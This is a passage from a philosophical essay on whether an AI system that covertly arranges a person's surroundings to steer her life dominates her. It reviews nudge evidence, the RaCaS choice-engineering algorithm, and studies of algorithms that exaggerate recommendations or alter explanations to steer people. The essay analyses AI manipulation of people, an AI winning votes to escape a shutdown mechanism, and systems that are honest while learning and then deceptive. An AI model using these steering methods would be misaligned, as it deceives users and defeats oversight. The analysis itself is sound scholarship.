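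Many people would sensibly choose the first town. Their choice shows that safety matters to them, perhaps more than independence, but not that they would be independent there. Small probabilities also add up. If Ruth makes a thousand important choices in her life, and the system has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of blocking each, the chance that it blocks at least one is about 63%. She would also need some way to know that the figure was one in a thousand. She could judge a neighbour from long experience of people, but she has no comparable experience of the system, which can also influence what she learns about it.

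### The ubiquity objection

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny argues that if others' mere power over a person were enough to make her unfree, nobody could ever be free. Ruth's neighbours could keep her indoors tomorrow if they all decided to, and so could any large enough group of strangers. Building on earlier work by Thomas Simpson, Kolodny concludes that republicans have to regard everyone as permanently dominated by the groups that might form against them.

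Pettit replies that this confuses two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *that* some people will get together and acquire power over you, but you are dominated only if it is possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you now. A crowd of strangers with no common plan isn't an agent, and people who don't know they could act together can't yet use that power. But an informal group can already dominate you, as when you walk into a café full of hostile racists and each knows that the others would back him if he told you to get out.

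Kolodny answers that ignorance is hardly an outside constraint on the strangers, and that their power will probably become known. Pettit accepts the second point, but says it means only that domination is likely in the future, not that it exists now.

The shops, the railway, the landlord and the shipping company together always had enough control over Ruth's surroundings to move her to the coast. They didn't jointly dominate her, because none of them had thought of moving her and they had no way to coordinate. Once the system can coordinate them, the system has that power, even though each of them goes on doing roughly what it did before. On this view, the arrival of a capable enough coordinator can make people unfree without any change in who owns what.

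Kolodny prefers to object to subordination, or ranking beneath another person. As Pettit describes it, subordination holds only between individual humans and requires them to notice the difference in power. It can disappear if the stronger party regrets the power and doesn't use it. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Nora's husband Torvald has legal power over her. If he felt only goodwill toward her and wished the law were different, she would no longer be subordinate to him, but he would still dominate her. Ruth isn't subordinate to the system either, since she doesn't know it exists and it isn't a person. If people run the system and she found out about them, she might be subordinate to them.

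### Power that people can check

Republicans need a state to protect people from one another, so they don't want to abolish power. They hold that power stops dominating people when those people can check it. An employee has less to fear from a manager if she can go to court or join a strike. Pettit doesn't demand complete protection, and allows that social norms or the prospect of public disapproval may sometimes be enough to restrain the powerful.

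He distinguishes three powers that a state could use to dominate its citizens:

- It could keep them inside its borders. A constitution can guarantee the right to leave.
- It could pick on individuals. General, public and stable laws, which independent courts apply, make this harder.
- It could impose whatever laws it liked on everybody. Elections limit this, as do protests, a free press and the right to challenge decisions in court.

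Pettit adds a test for whether these checks protect each person and not just the majority. Suppose the government decides to build a prison near your house. You will be annoyed, but under a good system you would have reason to think it was tough luck, because proper procedures would have led to the same decision even if no official had anything against you.

Kolodny objects that this only moves the problem. If the people can check the state, then they have power over each citizen, since they could stop checking it. Pettit answers that the people are a team with a few ready-made plans, such as voting and protesting, but no plan for persecuting a particular person. Similarly, drivers avoid collisions together by following the rules of the road, but that doesn't enable them to attack cyclists together. He concedes that a people might acquire such a power, and that this should worry us to the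 extent that it is probable.

So his answer relies partly on the difficulty of coordinating large numbers of people for a new purpose. Relying on this is reasonable among human beings, but much less so where one system can give thousands of strangers parts in a plan without telling them the plan exists.

### A mind that restrains itself

Ruth's system has all three of the powers that worry Pettit in a state. She can't move out of its reach, it works by dealing with her as an individual, and it sets its own aim for her. If she applied to the nursing school and didn't get in, she couldn't assume it was tough luck.

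Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that even a friendly superhuman AI would leave us in the position of well-treated pets, who run about the house because their owner allows it. The comparison recalls Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who said in 1970 that if we were lucky, machines might keep us as pets. Many researchers have since tried to work out how to make a superhuman AI friendly. Such an AI might consult us before every decision and follow our wishes. But people usually worry about superhuman AI because nobody could overthrow it, as citizens can ultimately overthrow a government that stops listening to them.

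Sparrow argues that even an AI built never to want to act against people would leave us at its mercy if it could still harm us should it want to. We would be free only if it *could not* act against us, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Making its motives permanent would also be dangerous, because any mistake in its idea of our interests would be permanent too.

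Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, applies this argument to a God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could overthrow him. If Sparrow's argument works, it seems that anyone who values freedom should hope there is no God, which many people will find hard to accept. Luck also points out that philosophers don't usually deny that God is an agent just because a perfectly good being can't want to do evil. An AI that couldn't want to harm people might therefore still be an agent.

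A republican could accept the comparison and say that even a good God would dominate us, but that people might have reasons to welcome him anyway, since they want other things besides freedom. Somebody might likewise accept the rule of a friendly AI in return for an end to disease and war. They would be giving up some independence for those goods, and the AI's kindness wouldn't restore it. By the republican standard, then, a vastly superior mind's self-restraint can't be enough to make people free, because they also need a check that works even if the restraint fails.

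Such a check is hard to design when the danger is control over surroundings. Suppose the system lets Ruth's town vote every year on whether it may continue, much as citizens vote on a government, and a reliable mechanism shuts it down if it loses. Between votes, the system still chooses much of what the voters read, whom they meet and how well their lives go. If it can get Ruth to move to a port town, it may well be able to get most of her neighbours to vote yes, and then the shutdown mechanism would never be triggered, however reliable it is.

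## How far people have been steered by their surroundings alone

Whether a system could win every such vote depends on how far anyone can change what people do by changing what they come across. If the effects are small, Sunstein and Thaler's position looks stronger, because small effects suggest that most people find it easy to refuse. The size of the effects also matters to republicans, who object to power even when nobody uses it, because a system that would fail if it tried to move Ruth to the coast doesn't have power over where she lives.

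Most of the evidence comes from trials of ordinary nudges. A few experiments are closer to Ruth's case because someone tried to steer people as far as possible towards an arbitrary target.

### Ordinary nudges

In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined 447 results from 212 publications on nudging and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. A standard deviation is a measure of how much individuals ordinarily differ from one another. If half of a cafeteria's customers would take fruit without a nudge, an effect of this size would raise the share to roughly two thirds.

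This average is probably much too high, because trials that find an effect are more likely to be published than trials that don't. Small trials make the problem worse. Only a large difference counts as statistically significant in a small trial, so the published ones tend to be those in which chance exaggerated the effect. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data using a range of models of this selection, giving the most weight to those that predicted the data best. The average fell to 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.14. In the cafeteria, an effect of 0.04 would raise the share of customers who take fruit from 50% to about 52%.

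The title *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier and colleagues, 2022) is a little stronger than the paper's results. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average effect was 0.11 and the data weakly favoured the existence of some effect. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

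The results also differ by type of nudge:

| Type | Example | Average as published | Average after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | A label showing calories | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Structure | A default, or the order of the dishes | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) |
| Assistance | A reminder | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Labels and reminders are mostly messages. Structure nudges rearrange the options themselves, so they are the closest of the three to steering from outside. Maier and colleagues are least certain about this type, and their data don't settle whether the average structure nudge has any effect.

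Later syntheses haven't settled the argument. Hu and colleagues (2025) pooled fourteen earlier meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that their average effect was 0.27, which stayed about the same under one correction for publication bias but fell to 0.004 under another that allows for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, covered financial incentives and training as well as nudges, and their average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* warns that anyone who misjudges how much bias a field contains will also get the correction wrong.

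### Why a low average may not reassure Ruth

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the near-zero averages are misleading. The models that correct for unpublished results assume that the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, nearly half of all nudges must backfire. But about 91% of the published effects are positive, so researchers would have to have left many failures unpublished. The published record could look much the same if most nudges do very little, some work well and few backfire, and the average would then be well above zero. Using only the positive results, and without assuming a bell curve, Replication Index estimates an average of 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60.

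The objection to the bell curve is good, but the average of the positive results can mislead. Suppose half of all nudges had a true effect of +0.3 and half had −0.3. The positive ones would average 0.3, yet a government that picked nudges blindly would achieve nothing on average. The average of the positive results does show that some nudges work. Maier and colleagues also accept this, since they found evidence that effects vary in every area except finance.

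An arranger who can try things and keep what works can benefit from variation in effects, which is a nuisance to a government that has to choose one letter for everybody. Replication Index puts the standard deviation of the true effects in Maier and colleagues' model at about 0.3. If an arranger drew ten nudges at random from a bell curve with an average of 0.04 and that standard deviation, the best would have an expected effect of about 0.5, more than the original headline figure.

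This calculation overstates what the arranger could achieve, because much of the variation is between different choices, places and groups of people rather than between ten ways of influencing the same decision. The arranger also needs enough observations to tell which nudge is best. But Ruth's system has years to find out what works on her, so the average effect of a nudge on a stranger isn't a good guide to what the system could do with that knowledge.

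### Letters from the government

Publication bias is less of a problem when researchers can see every trial, including the failures. For *RCTs to Scale* (2020), DellaVigna and Linos obtained the complete records of two teams that design nudges for American government agencies. They compared 126 trials from these records, involving over 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals.

In the academic trials, the average nudge raised the share of people doing what the designers wanted by 8.7 percentage points. In the government trials it raised the share by 1.4 points, from 17.2% to 18.6%, which means that only about fourteen of every thousand people who received the nudge acted differently because of it. That is still a real effect, and often worth having when the agency only has to reword a letter it was going to send anyway.

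The academic trials were much smaller, with 484 people in a typical group compared with 10,006 in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a trial with no significant results had only about a one in ten chance of being published in a journal. Allowing for this reduces the academic average to 3.2 points. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) doubt in *Meaningless Means #2* that the academic average means much, because they think it includes some invalid tests and combines results that can't sensibly be compared.

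Publication bias may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups of trials also tested different things. Academics more often met people face to face or changed how a choice was presented, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails. These differences could account for about two thirds of the gap if trial size is ignored, but the two explanations overlap because face-to-face trials also tend to be small.

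So the most reliable large body of evidence about nudges is mainly about rewording messages. It is a good guide to what would happen if a system wrote to Ruth to recommend the coast, but a much weaker guide to what would happen if the system found a harbour pilot for the flat next door.

### Defaults and portions

Defaults seem to be stronger than other nudges. Szaszi and colleagues, who are otherwise pessimistic about nudges, name defaults as an exception. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that in Hu and colleagues' synthesis, the category that contains defaults had the largest average effect, 0.40 compared with 0.23 for information nudges, although the difference wasn't statistically reliable. The government trials provide little evidence on this because agencies can rarely change a default, and DellaVigna and Linos excluded the one trial that did.

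One likely reason is the inertia that Sunstein and Thaler described. A reminder works only on people who read it, agree and act, whereas a default also affects people who do nothing. *Defaults at Work*, which describes a field experiment on getting office staff to work standing up, attributes the effect to mental laziness and a preference for leaving things as they are.

But if Ruth ignores everything that happens to her, she stays in her flat and keeps the books for the building firm instead of ending up on the coast. Defaults are so effective because people tend to do nothing, and here that tendency worked against the system. To benefit from it, the system would first have had to change the default, for instance by getting her landlord to sell the building, which would be a much bigger intervention than a nudge.

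Bigger interventions can have bigger effects. The most extreme result in Mertens and colleagues' data comes from a real cafeteria, where Diliberti and colleagues (2004) served larger portions on some days than on others. Customers ate more when they were served more. The recorded effect was an absurdly large 3.08, which Replication Index traced to the way the researchers had measured eating. Everyone who cleared their plate got the same score, so the scores varied very little, and dividing by that small variation inflated the effect. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.8. That is still twice the published average for nudges, but the researchers changed the amount of food on the plate, not just how they presented it.

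The evidence for some of the subtler tricks is weaker. Earlier, the system considered getting Ruth a second offer from a worse shipping company so that the first would look good. One of the papers supporting such decoys as nudges reported that adding a worse option made people wash their hands more, but the journal has since retracted it. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) lists it among several influential results that turned out to be false.

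### A competition to steer strangers

Most people who design nudges want to help, and they can usually make only one small change. Finding out what a determined designer could do requires an experiment in which the designer's only aim is to steer. Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced such an experiment, a contest between researchers, in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*.

Each participant sat at a screen and chose between two options 100 times, trying to collect as many cents as possible. After each choice they learned whether it had earned them a cent, but not whether the other option would have. Before the session, the organisers had secretly made one option the target. A contestant's algorithm decided where the rewards would be. On each turn it could put a reward behind either option, both or neither, but it had to put exactly 25 behind each option over the 100 turns.

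This last rule makes the experiment useful. Without it, a designer's best plan would be to put every reward behind the target, and the researchers would learn only that people choose the option that pays more. With equal rewards, a designer can steer people only through timing and placement. Nobody argues with the participants or tells them which side is better, and all the money they find is real.

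Contestants could enter a fixed schedule, set in advance and the same for every participant, or an adaptive one, which responded to each participant's choices. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible fixed schedules, too many to test on people. Dan and Loewenstein suggested using a mathematical model of how people learn to search for a good one. They demonstrated this on a simulated player that used Q-learning, a standard model in which the player keeps a running estimate of each option's reward and usually picks the option with the higher estimate.

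A simple plan that put the target's rewards first and the other side's last got the simulated player to choose the target 55% of the time. Schedules designed with a model did better, but only if it was the right model:

| The designer's model of the player | Fixed schedule | Adaptive schedule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 64% | 70% |
| Wrong | 53% | 52% |

A neural network trained on the simulated player produced the adaptive schedule in this demonstration. In 2020, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan applied a similar idea to people. They trained an adversary on a model of human learning so that it could push people's choices towards a target.

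### The carrot and the stick

In the competition, 3,521 people each faced one algorithm. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues won with an adaptive algorithm, RaCaS (short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), which got people to choose the target over the other option 69.8% of the time.

The idea came from watching colleagues try out earlier versions. According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the designers, the testers kept remarking that they had worked out the logic. This suggested that people enjoy finding a pattern, and might stay with an option in order to follow one. The algorithm gives them a pattern to find:

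1. For the first eleven turns, every second click on the target pays a cent.
2. The gap then grows in stages, until only every fifth click pays. Towards the end it shrinks again.
3. If the participant tries the other side, the pattern stops. It resumes only when they have gone back to the target.
4. If they make ten clicks in a row without a reward, the pattern becomes easier.

The algorithm also had to place 25 rewards on the other side. It put many of them on turns when the target would pay too. A participant who had worked out the pattern would expect a cent from the target on those turns, and so was unlikely to choose the other side. The algorithm put any remaining rewards in the last few turns, when most people had already formed their habits.

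Participants who tried the other side therefore often found nothing. They concluded that it gave fewer rewards and tried it less, which made it even easier to hide rewards there. Their conclusion was false but reasonable, given what had really happened to them. Ruth was in a similar position with her true reports about nursing schools. In the invented example of her evening classes, 80% of choices went the system's way. By the same measure, the 69.8% rate here means that about 0.12 bits of the designer's aim passed into each choice, again with no infiltration.

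The steering cost people only a few cents each. Participants facing RaCaS were doing their best to make money, but they earned about 25 cents on average, which is what they would have got by clicking at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28 cents, while the rest earned 24.6. Under the rival algorithms, the corresponding figures were 30.6 and 28.6.

The result is fairly solid for its kind. The team entered two slightly different versions of the algorithm, which scored 70.4% and 69.2% with separate groups of people. The published effect size of 1.16 standard deviations isn't comparable with the figures for nudges, because averaging a hundred choices per person removes much of the chance variation, which shrinks the spread between people and makes the effect look larger.

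It's less clear why the algorithm worked. People may like being able to predict what comes next, like feeling in control, or dislike uncertainty. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Some participants resisted, and a few chose the target less often than the alternative.

### Who won?

The organisers' published account seems to contradict the winners. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, conclude that mathematical models were the most successful way to shape behaviour in the task. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the best schedule used a model called CATIE, which combines several tendencies, including inertia and exploration, and that it beat schedules based on Q-learning and on intuition. Yet RaCaS, which relied on an informal idea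 about patterns, supposedly beat all the others.

Both claims can be true if they concern different halves of the competition. The rules provided separate contests for fixed and adaptive schedules. The organisers' conclusion most likely refers to the fixed schedules, whereas RaCaS was adaptive. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues compare RaCaS with the best fixed schedule, which they put at about 65%.

Even among the fixed schedules, the mathematically designed one won only narrowly. The RaCaS team had also entered a fixed schedule designed by intuition, and *Behind RaCaS* says it scored roughly 64%, not significantly different from the winner. The organisers may have compared their model with the intuitive schedules as a group, while the team may have compared it only with the team's own best entry.

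The gap between 65% and 70% matters more for steering than the contest between mathematics and intuition. It suggests that watching someone and responding to them adds about five percentage points, even over a hundred clicks. The two kinds of schedule also differed in other ways, so some of the gap may come from the appeal of the pattern itself. But a fixed schedule can't withdraw the pattern when a participant looks elsewhere. In these terms, the cafeteria director has a fixed schedule and Ruth's system has an adaptive one.

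### Learning how to exaggerate

In *Decision-aid or Controller?*, Xu and Dean (2023) use a mathematical model to study how much an algorithm could steer someone if it knew exactly how they made decisions. The algorithm recommends a number to a person, who then makes the final decision. In one example, the person is a loan manager who is too cautious. When the algorithm reports that an applicant has a 0.8 chance of repaying, he acts as if the chance were 0.67.

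This manager in effect takes the square root of the odds he is shown, so he treats a chance of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, as odds of 2 to 1, a chance of about 0.67. To get him to act on odds of 4 to 1, the algorithm has to show him odds of 16 to 1, a chance of about 0.94, which exactly offsets his discounting.

The algorithm is truthful while it learns how the manager responds, but not when it steers the manager. Xu and Dean show that, under fairly general assumptions, an algorithm can work out a person's decision rule from past interactions in which it made only honest recommendations. A system that has always been honest could therefore have already learned enough from those interactions to start steering.

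These results describe the best case for the algorithm. The model assumes that the algorithm starts with the ideal decision and a correct account of which facts the person pays attention to, and that the person has no information that the algorithm lacks. Real managers have often met the applicant, so they may have such information.

But if the manager realises what is happening, he will discount whatever he hears, the algorithm will exaggerate more to compensate, and so on. Xu and Dean treat this as a version of "cheap talk", a game in which one side has information and the other decides, which the economists Crawford and Sobel analysed in 1982. They prove that in every equilibrium the algorithm can convey only a range that contains the right answer.

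A simple case shows why. Suppose the best decision for the manager is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the algorithm's target is always 0.1 higher. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and its target. If the algorithm named an exact figure, it would do better by adding 0.1, so the manager wouldn't believe it. But he can believe it if it only ever reports "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". He then picks the middle of the reported range, either 0.15 or 0.65. When the best decision for him is exactly 0.3, the algorithm's target is 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by misreporting. If its target were 0.25 higher or more, the manager couldn't believe any report and would do best to ignore it.

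Wariness is thus a real defence, although it makes the manager lose a lot of useful information. It would help Ruth much less. A recommendation is cheap talk because the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't check it, whereas a job offer from a shipping company isn't a claim about anything. Even if she suspected the worst of whoever arranged it, the salary would still be real. She might reasonably refuse on principle any job she thought someone had planned for her, but then she would be giving up good jobs, and she would first have to know about the plan.

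### Explanations and feeds

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used a model of human decisions to try to steer real people. Participants judged, for example, whether a defendant would reoffend, with help from an AI system that gave a prediction and explained it by showing how much each fact had contributed. The researchers trained their model on the responses of 272 earlier participants. They left the AI system's predictions unchanged but altered its explanations, using the model to find ones that would push people towards a chosen answer, such as predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants wouldn't.

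The method made people's decisions less fair, as intended, and most people noticed nothing odd about the explanations. When the researchers used it to push people towards correct answers, people's decisions improved in most of the tasks. The steering worked through what a machine told people, so it was partly persuasion. But the result is relevant to the simulations in which a wrong model of the player was nearly useless, because the models in this experiment predicted people's decisions correctly only 65% to 79% of the time and were still accurate enough for the steering to work.

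Experiments on social media feeds are closer to everyday life, because they change which posts people see without changing the posts. One of the larger experiments recruited about 7,000 people and tested five ways of ranking their feeds, two of which used Google Jigsaw software meant to favour posts that appeal across political divides. Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* reports that about 5,000 of the participants answered a survey shortly before an election on 5 November. Unlike laboratory studies, trials like this can follow people for months in their own homes, but they alter only one of many sources of information and leave the rest of the participants' surroundings, such as their jobs and neighbours, unchanged.

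### From a hundred clicks to a whole life

Nobody has run an experiment in which one arranger controls most of what a person encounters for years, and no ethics committee would allow it. Researchers can only estimate the effect by extrapolating from studies of letters and clicks, and there are reasons to adjust that estimate both up and down.

The competition probably understates what an arranger could do, because its rules were strict. Ruth's system didn't have to make nursing and shipping equally rewarding, so it could improve one and let the other get worse. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues admit that several of their design choices were arbitrary, and regard 69.8% as a minimum for this kind of algorithm. They had a few dozen clicks to learn from for each person. A system that has watched somebody for ten years has far more data, and the AI systems of 2026 are much better at using it than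 those available when the competition opened.

Some decisions are also hard to reverse. A participant in the competition could freely switch sides on the next click, so the designer had to influence every choice separately. If Ruth moves to the port town, she signs a lease and starts a job, and moving back would be expensive, so the system has to succeed only once. *Emotion Beyond Bias* notes that effects in the nudge trials look larger for food and the environment, where a single choice is often enough, than for health, where people have to keep up the new behaviour. The differences aren't statistically reliable, so they are at most a hint that one-time choices are easier to steer.

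An arranger can also try many times, but how much this helps depends on whether steering adds a fixed number of percentage points to the probability of acting or raises it in proportion, and the trials don't show which. Suppose Ruth has twenty separate opportunities over ten years to move to the coast, and left to herself would take each with a probability of 1%. She would then have about an 18% chance of moving. The government nudges raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, or about 8% of what it had been. If steering adds 1.4 points to each of Ruth's probabilities, her overall chance rises to 38%. If it instead raises each probability by 8% of its value, her overall chance is only about 20%. The two assumptions give about the same result for people who were already quite likely to act, but very different results for someone who hardly ever considers moving.

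There are also good reasons to expect less influence. Participants in the competition had no reason to prefer either option and only a few cents at stake, so it wasn't worth thinking hard. People usually give more thought to where they will live. Ruth had also wanted to be a nurse for years. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites evidence that a nudge's success depends on whether it encourages something the person already wanted, so the system's success may have depended on Ruth having nothing against the sea.

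Influence also fades. When companies stop sending households reports that compare their energy use with their neighbours', the effect shrinks by 10% to 20% a year. At that rate, between a third and three fifths of it would be left after five years. An arranger who is still at work can renew the influence, but that takes effort and gives the person more chances to notice.

Plans that run for years can go wrong in ways that a hundred clicks can't. The harbour pilot might turn out to be dull, or Ruth might fall in love with somebody who hates the coast. An adaptive system can recover from some of these problems if it detects them in time. The simulations suggest that it would do badly if its model of her were wrong from the start, though it would presumably correct many of its mistakes if it kept checking its predictions against her behaviour.

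The participants in the competition made their choices alone. If two of them had compared results, they would soon have discovered that the other side paid just as well. Ruth could talk to her sister or her colleagues, or ask a nurse what the work is like. Such conversations protect people a good deal in ordinary life, where no single company or official decides what everyone they know has seen and heard. They would protect Ruth much less if the system were also arranging what her sister came across.

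## Whether openness, consent or later approval makes the steering acceptable

In *Of Power*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), Locke imagines that somebody carries a sleeping man into a room and locks the door. A person the man has been longing to see is also in the room. The man wakes up, doesn't know he is locked in, and stays because he is delighted with the company. Locke thinks he stays voluntarily but isn't free, because he couldn't leave if he wanted to. The lock and his own wishes are each enough to keep him there. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke On Freedom* point out, his wishes can still be a real cause of his staying.

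Someone might defend whoever locked the door by saying that the man was glad afterwards, that there was a notice on the door, or that he had agreed beforehand. They could defend Ruth's system in the same three ways.

Ruth's case differs from his in that nobody locked anything. For Locke, a person is free to do something if they would do it if they preferred to, and would refrain if they preferred not to. Ruth passes this test, since she would have stayed at the building firm if she had preferred to. Locke thought it absurd to ask whether people are also free to prefer what they prefer, but the system worked on Ruth's preferences. He also thought people change their lives because they are uneasy where they are, rather than because they see a greater good elsewhere. If he is right, an arranger can change what Ruth prefers by making her present life slightly worse.

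### Being glad afterwards

Suppose Ruth likes the coast and would still say so if she learned how she came to be there. This seems to count in the system's favour by the standard in Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008), which is that a good nudge leaves people "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) explains that the standard works differently depending on what the person wanted beforehand.

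Steering is easiest to accept when the person already wanted the result. Luke has heart disease and forgets his pills, so his doctor sends him text reminders, and he is glad to get them. Ted wishes he didn't smoke, and quits when his government requires frightening pictures on cigarette packets. Sunstein compares this kind of help to a satnav, which picks the route to a destination the driver has chosen.

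Sunstein concedes that approval can't show which nudge to choose in the harder cases of Mary and Thomas, who will approve whichever way someone nudges them. Mary is enrolled by default in a cheap health plan with limited cover, likes it, and doesn't switch. She would also have liked an expensive plan with generous cover if that had been the default. Thomas, who is seriously ill, agrees to an operation if his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, and declines if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. In such cases, Sunstein would look directly at people's welfare, or at what well-informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. He thinks the approval standard still rules out nudges whose results people dislike. But he admits this may not be much comfort, and recalls the end of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother.

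The economist Robert Sugden thinks the problem goes deeper. Sunstein treats a nudge as replacing one preference with another, but Sugden thinks Thomas's preference depends on how he sees the matter at the time. On the way to the operating theatre, Thomas might read a website that presents the same facts the other way round, and wish he had refused. He has then made two conflicting judgments, and asking him can't settle which one the standard should use, because his answer depends on when you ask. Thaler and Sunstein could appeal to what he would prefer if he made no mistakes, but Sugden sees no psychological basis for thinking that people have such inner preferences. *Banishing the inner econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* accepts that people construct their preferences when they face a choice, and defends a different standard for deciding when they are choosing badly.

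The system's record with Ruth is worse than the nudger's with Mary, because Ruth did have a preference beforehand, for nursing. Her later approval is still some evidence that the move was good for her. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of people are glad afterwards if a system steers them somewhere good for them, and that 60% are glad even if the place is bad for them, because they make friends and get used to it. If you initially thought the move was equally likely to be good or bad for Ruth, learning that she was glad would raise the probability that it was good from 50% to 61%. Learning that she was unhappy would lower it to 11%. Disapproval is therefore much stronger evidence than approval, and if the system could also arrange for people to be glad, their approval would no longer be evidence that the move was good for them.

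Elster (1983) raises a more general version of the problem in *Sour Grapes*. A fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. If welfare consists of getting what you want, the fox loses nothing by going without them, but it has stopped wanting them only because it can't have them. Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences, and Pettit's argument about the prisoner relies on the same tendency. Elster distinguishes the fox from a Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want only what he can have, because the fox doesn't notice its wants changing.

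Some of what happened to Ruth resembles the fox's case. After months of true reports about waiting lists, she may have decided that nursing had never suited her. Her liking for the sea is different, because the system produced it mainly by making the coast attractive. It would also be odd to distrust every preference that adapts to circumstances. People who move because of a spouse's job often come to love the new town, and they aren't mistaken to love it.

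### Whose values are they?

Perhaps it doesn't matter where a desire came from, as long as the person endorses it. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compares a drug addict who hates his craving with one who is delighted with his and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt grants that the second man couldn't have resisted the drug, but holds that he takes it freely because he wants to be moved by his desire for it. On this view, Ruth moved freely if, on reflection, she is content to be someone who wants to live by the sea. In a 2002 reply to the philosopher John Martin Fischer, Frankfurt accepted that if a manipulator gave someone a whole new character, that person would be responsible for what they went on to do because of it.

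A case in Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) makes it difficult to believe that later approval is enough to make steering acceptable. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because she came to value philosophy above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly replace Beth's values with a copy of Ann's. Beth then works as hard as Ann, and when she reflects on her new values, she approves of them wholeheartedly. Their minds are now alike in the relevant ways, but Mele thinks Ann is autonomous in living by these values and Beth isn't, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to control her own mental life.

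The brainwashers also crossed Beth's boundary, so her case doesn't show that steering from outside has the same effect. A closer example is *Walden Two* (1948), a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a community whose planners shape members from infancy, mostly through rewards, to want what suits the community. Its founder, Frazier, is proud that members do whatever they like. In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), Robert Kane calls this covert nonconstraining control, in which people willingly do what their controllers want and never feel frustrated. Kane says the members have plenty of freedom to do as they please, but aren't the ultimate source of their own purposes.

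One objection is that everyone's values come from parents, teachers, friends and luck, and nobody chose the values with which they first judged other values. Kane concludes from this that free will requires some choices that the past doesn't fully determine. Such choices wouldn't protect Ruth from being steered. In the example of the evening classes, her choice was partly a matter of chance, but the system still got the intended result 99.2% of the time by asking again.

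Those who reject Kane's conclusion need some other difference between Walden Two and an ordinary childhood, and intention is one candidate. In *Elbow Room* (1984), Daniel Dennett argues that the past doesn't control us, because control requires a controller who wants us to do something. But parents also want their children to do things, and the same events could have given Ruth the same values by chance. Intention seems to matter most when the arranger keeps correcting course, because chance events don't adjust when someone refuses.

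Mele himself answers that bad influences bypass a person's reflection. This explains Beth's case well, but it implies that Ruth's system was largely acceptable, because it gave her things to reflect on. It is also hard to apply to Skinner's infants, who can do little reflecting.

The more promising test is whether people can later revise the values others have given them. Someone with a strict religious upbringing can leave home at eighteen, meet people who believe other things, and change their mind. Ruth's mental abilities are intact, so she could in principle reconsider nursing at any time. But her parents' influence weakened when she left home, whereas the system still chooses what she comes across as she reconsiders. By this test, an arranger who stopped would have a much better defence than one who carried on, even if both had produced the same values.

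### What a warning changes

A notice on the door of Locke's room wouldn't unlock it, but a warning might do more for Ruth, whose doors were already open. If she knew that something wanted her on the coast, she could take that into account. The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested that nudges "work best in the dark", and researchers have since tested this, mostly with default options.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers to complete an imaginary advance directive, a form stating what treatment they would want if they were dying and too ill to say. (The article gives the number of participants as both 758 and 1,027.) The form already had an answer ticked for each of five treatments, such as dialysis and a feeding tube. Each person was randomly given a form whose ticked answers would prolong life or one whose ticked answers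 favoured comfort. The researchers told some people about the ticked answers beforehand and others afterwards. They explained that other people had received the opposite form, so nobody who had heard this had reason to take the ticks as advice. Everybody then completed a second form with nothing ticked.

| When people learned about the default | Chose comfort, comfort default | Chose comfort, prolonging default | Difference |
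| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not yet told | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| Told beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Told afterwards, choosing again with no default | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

The warning seems to have reduced the default's effect by about two fifths. The default had almost no effect on a broader question about people's overall goal, and around four in five said comfort whichever form they had. People apparently resist a default quite well when they already have a firm view, whether or not they are warned.

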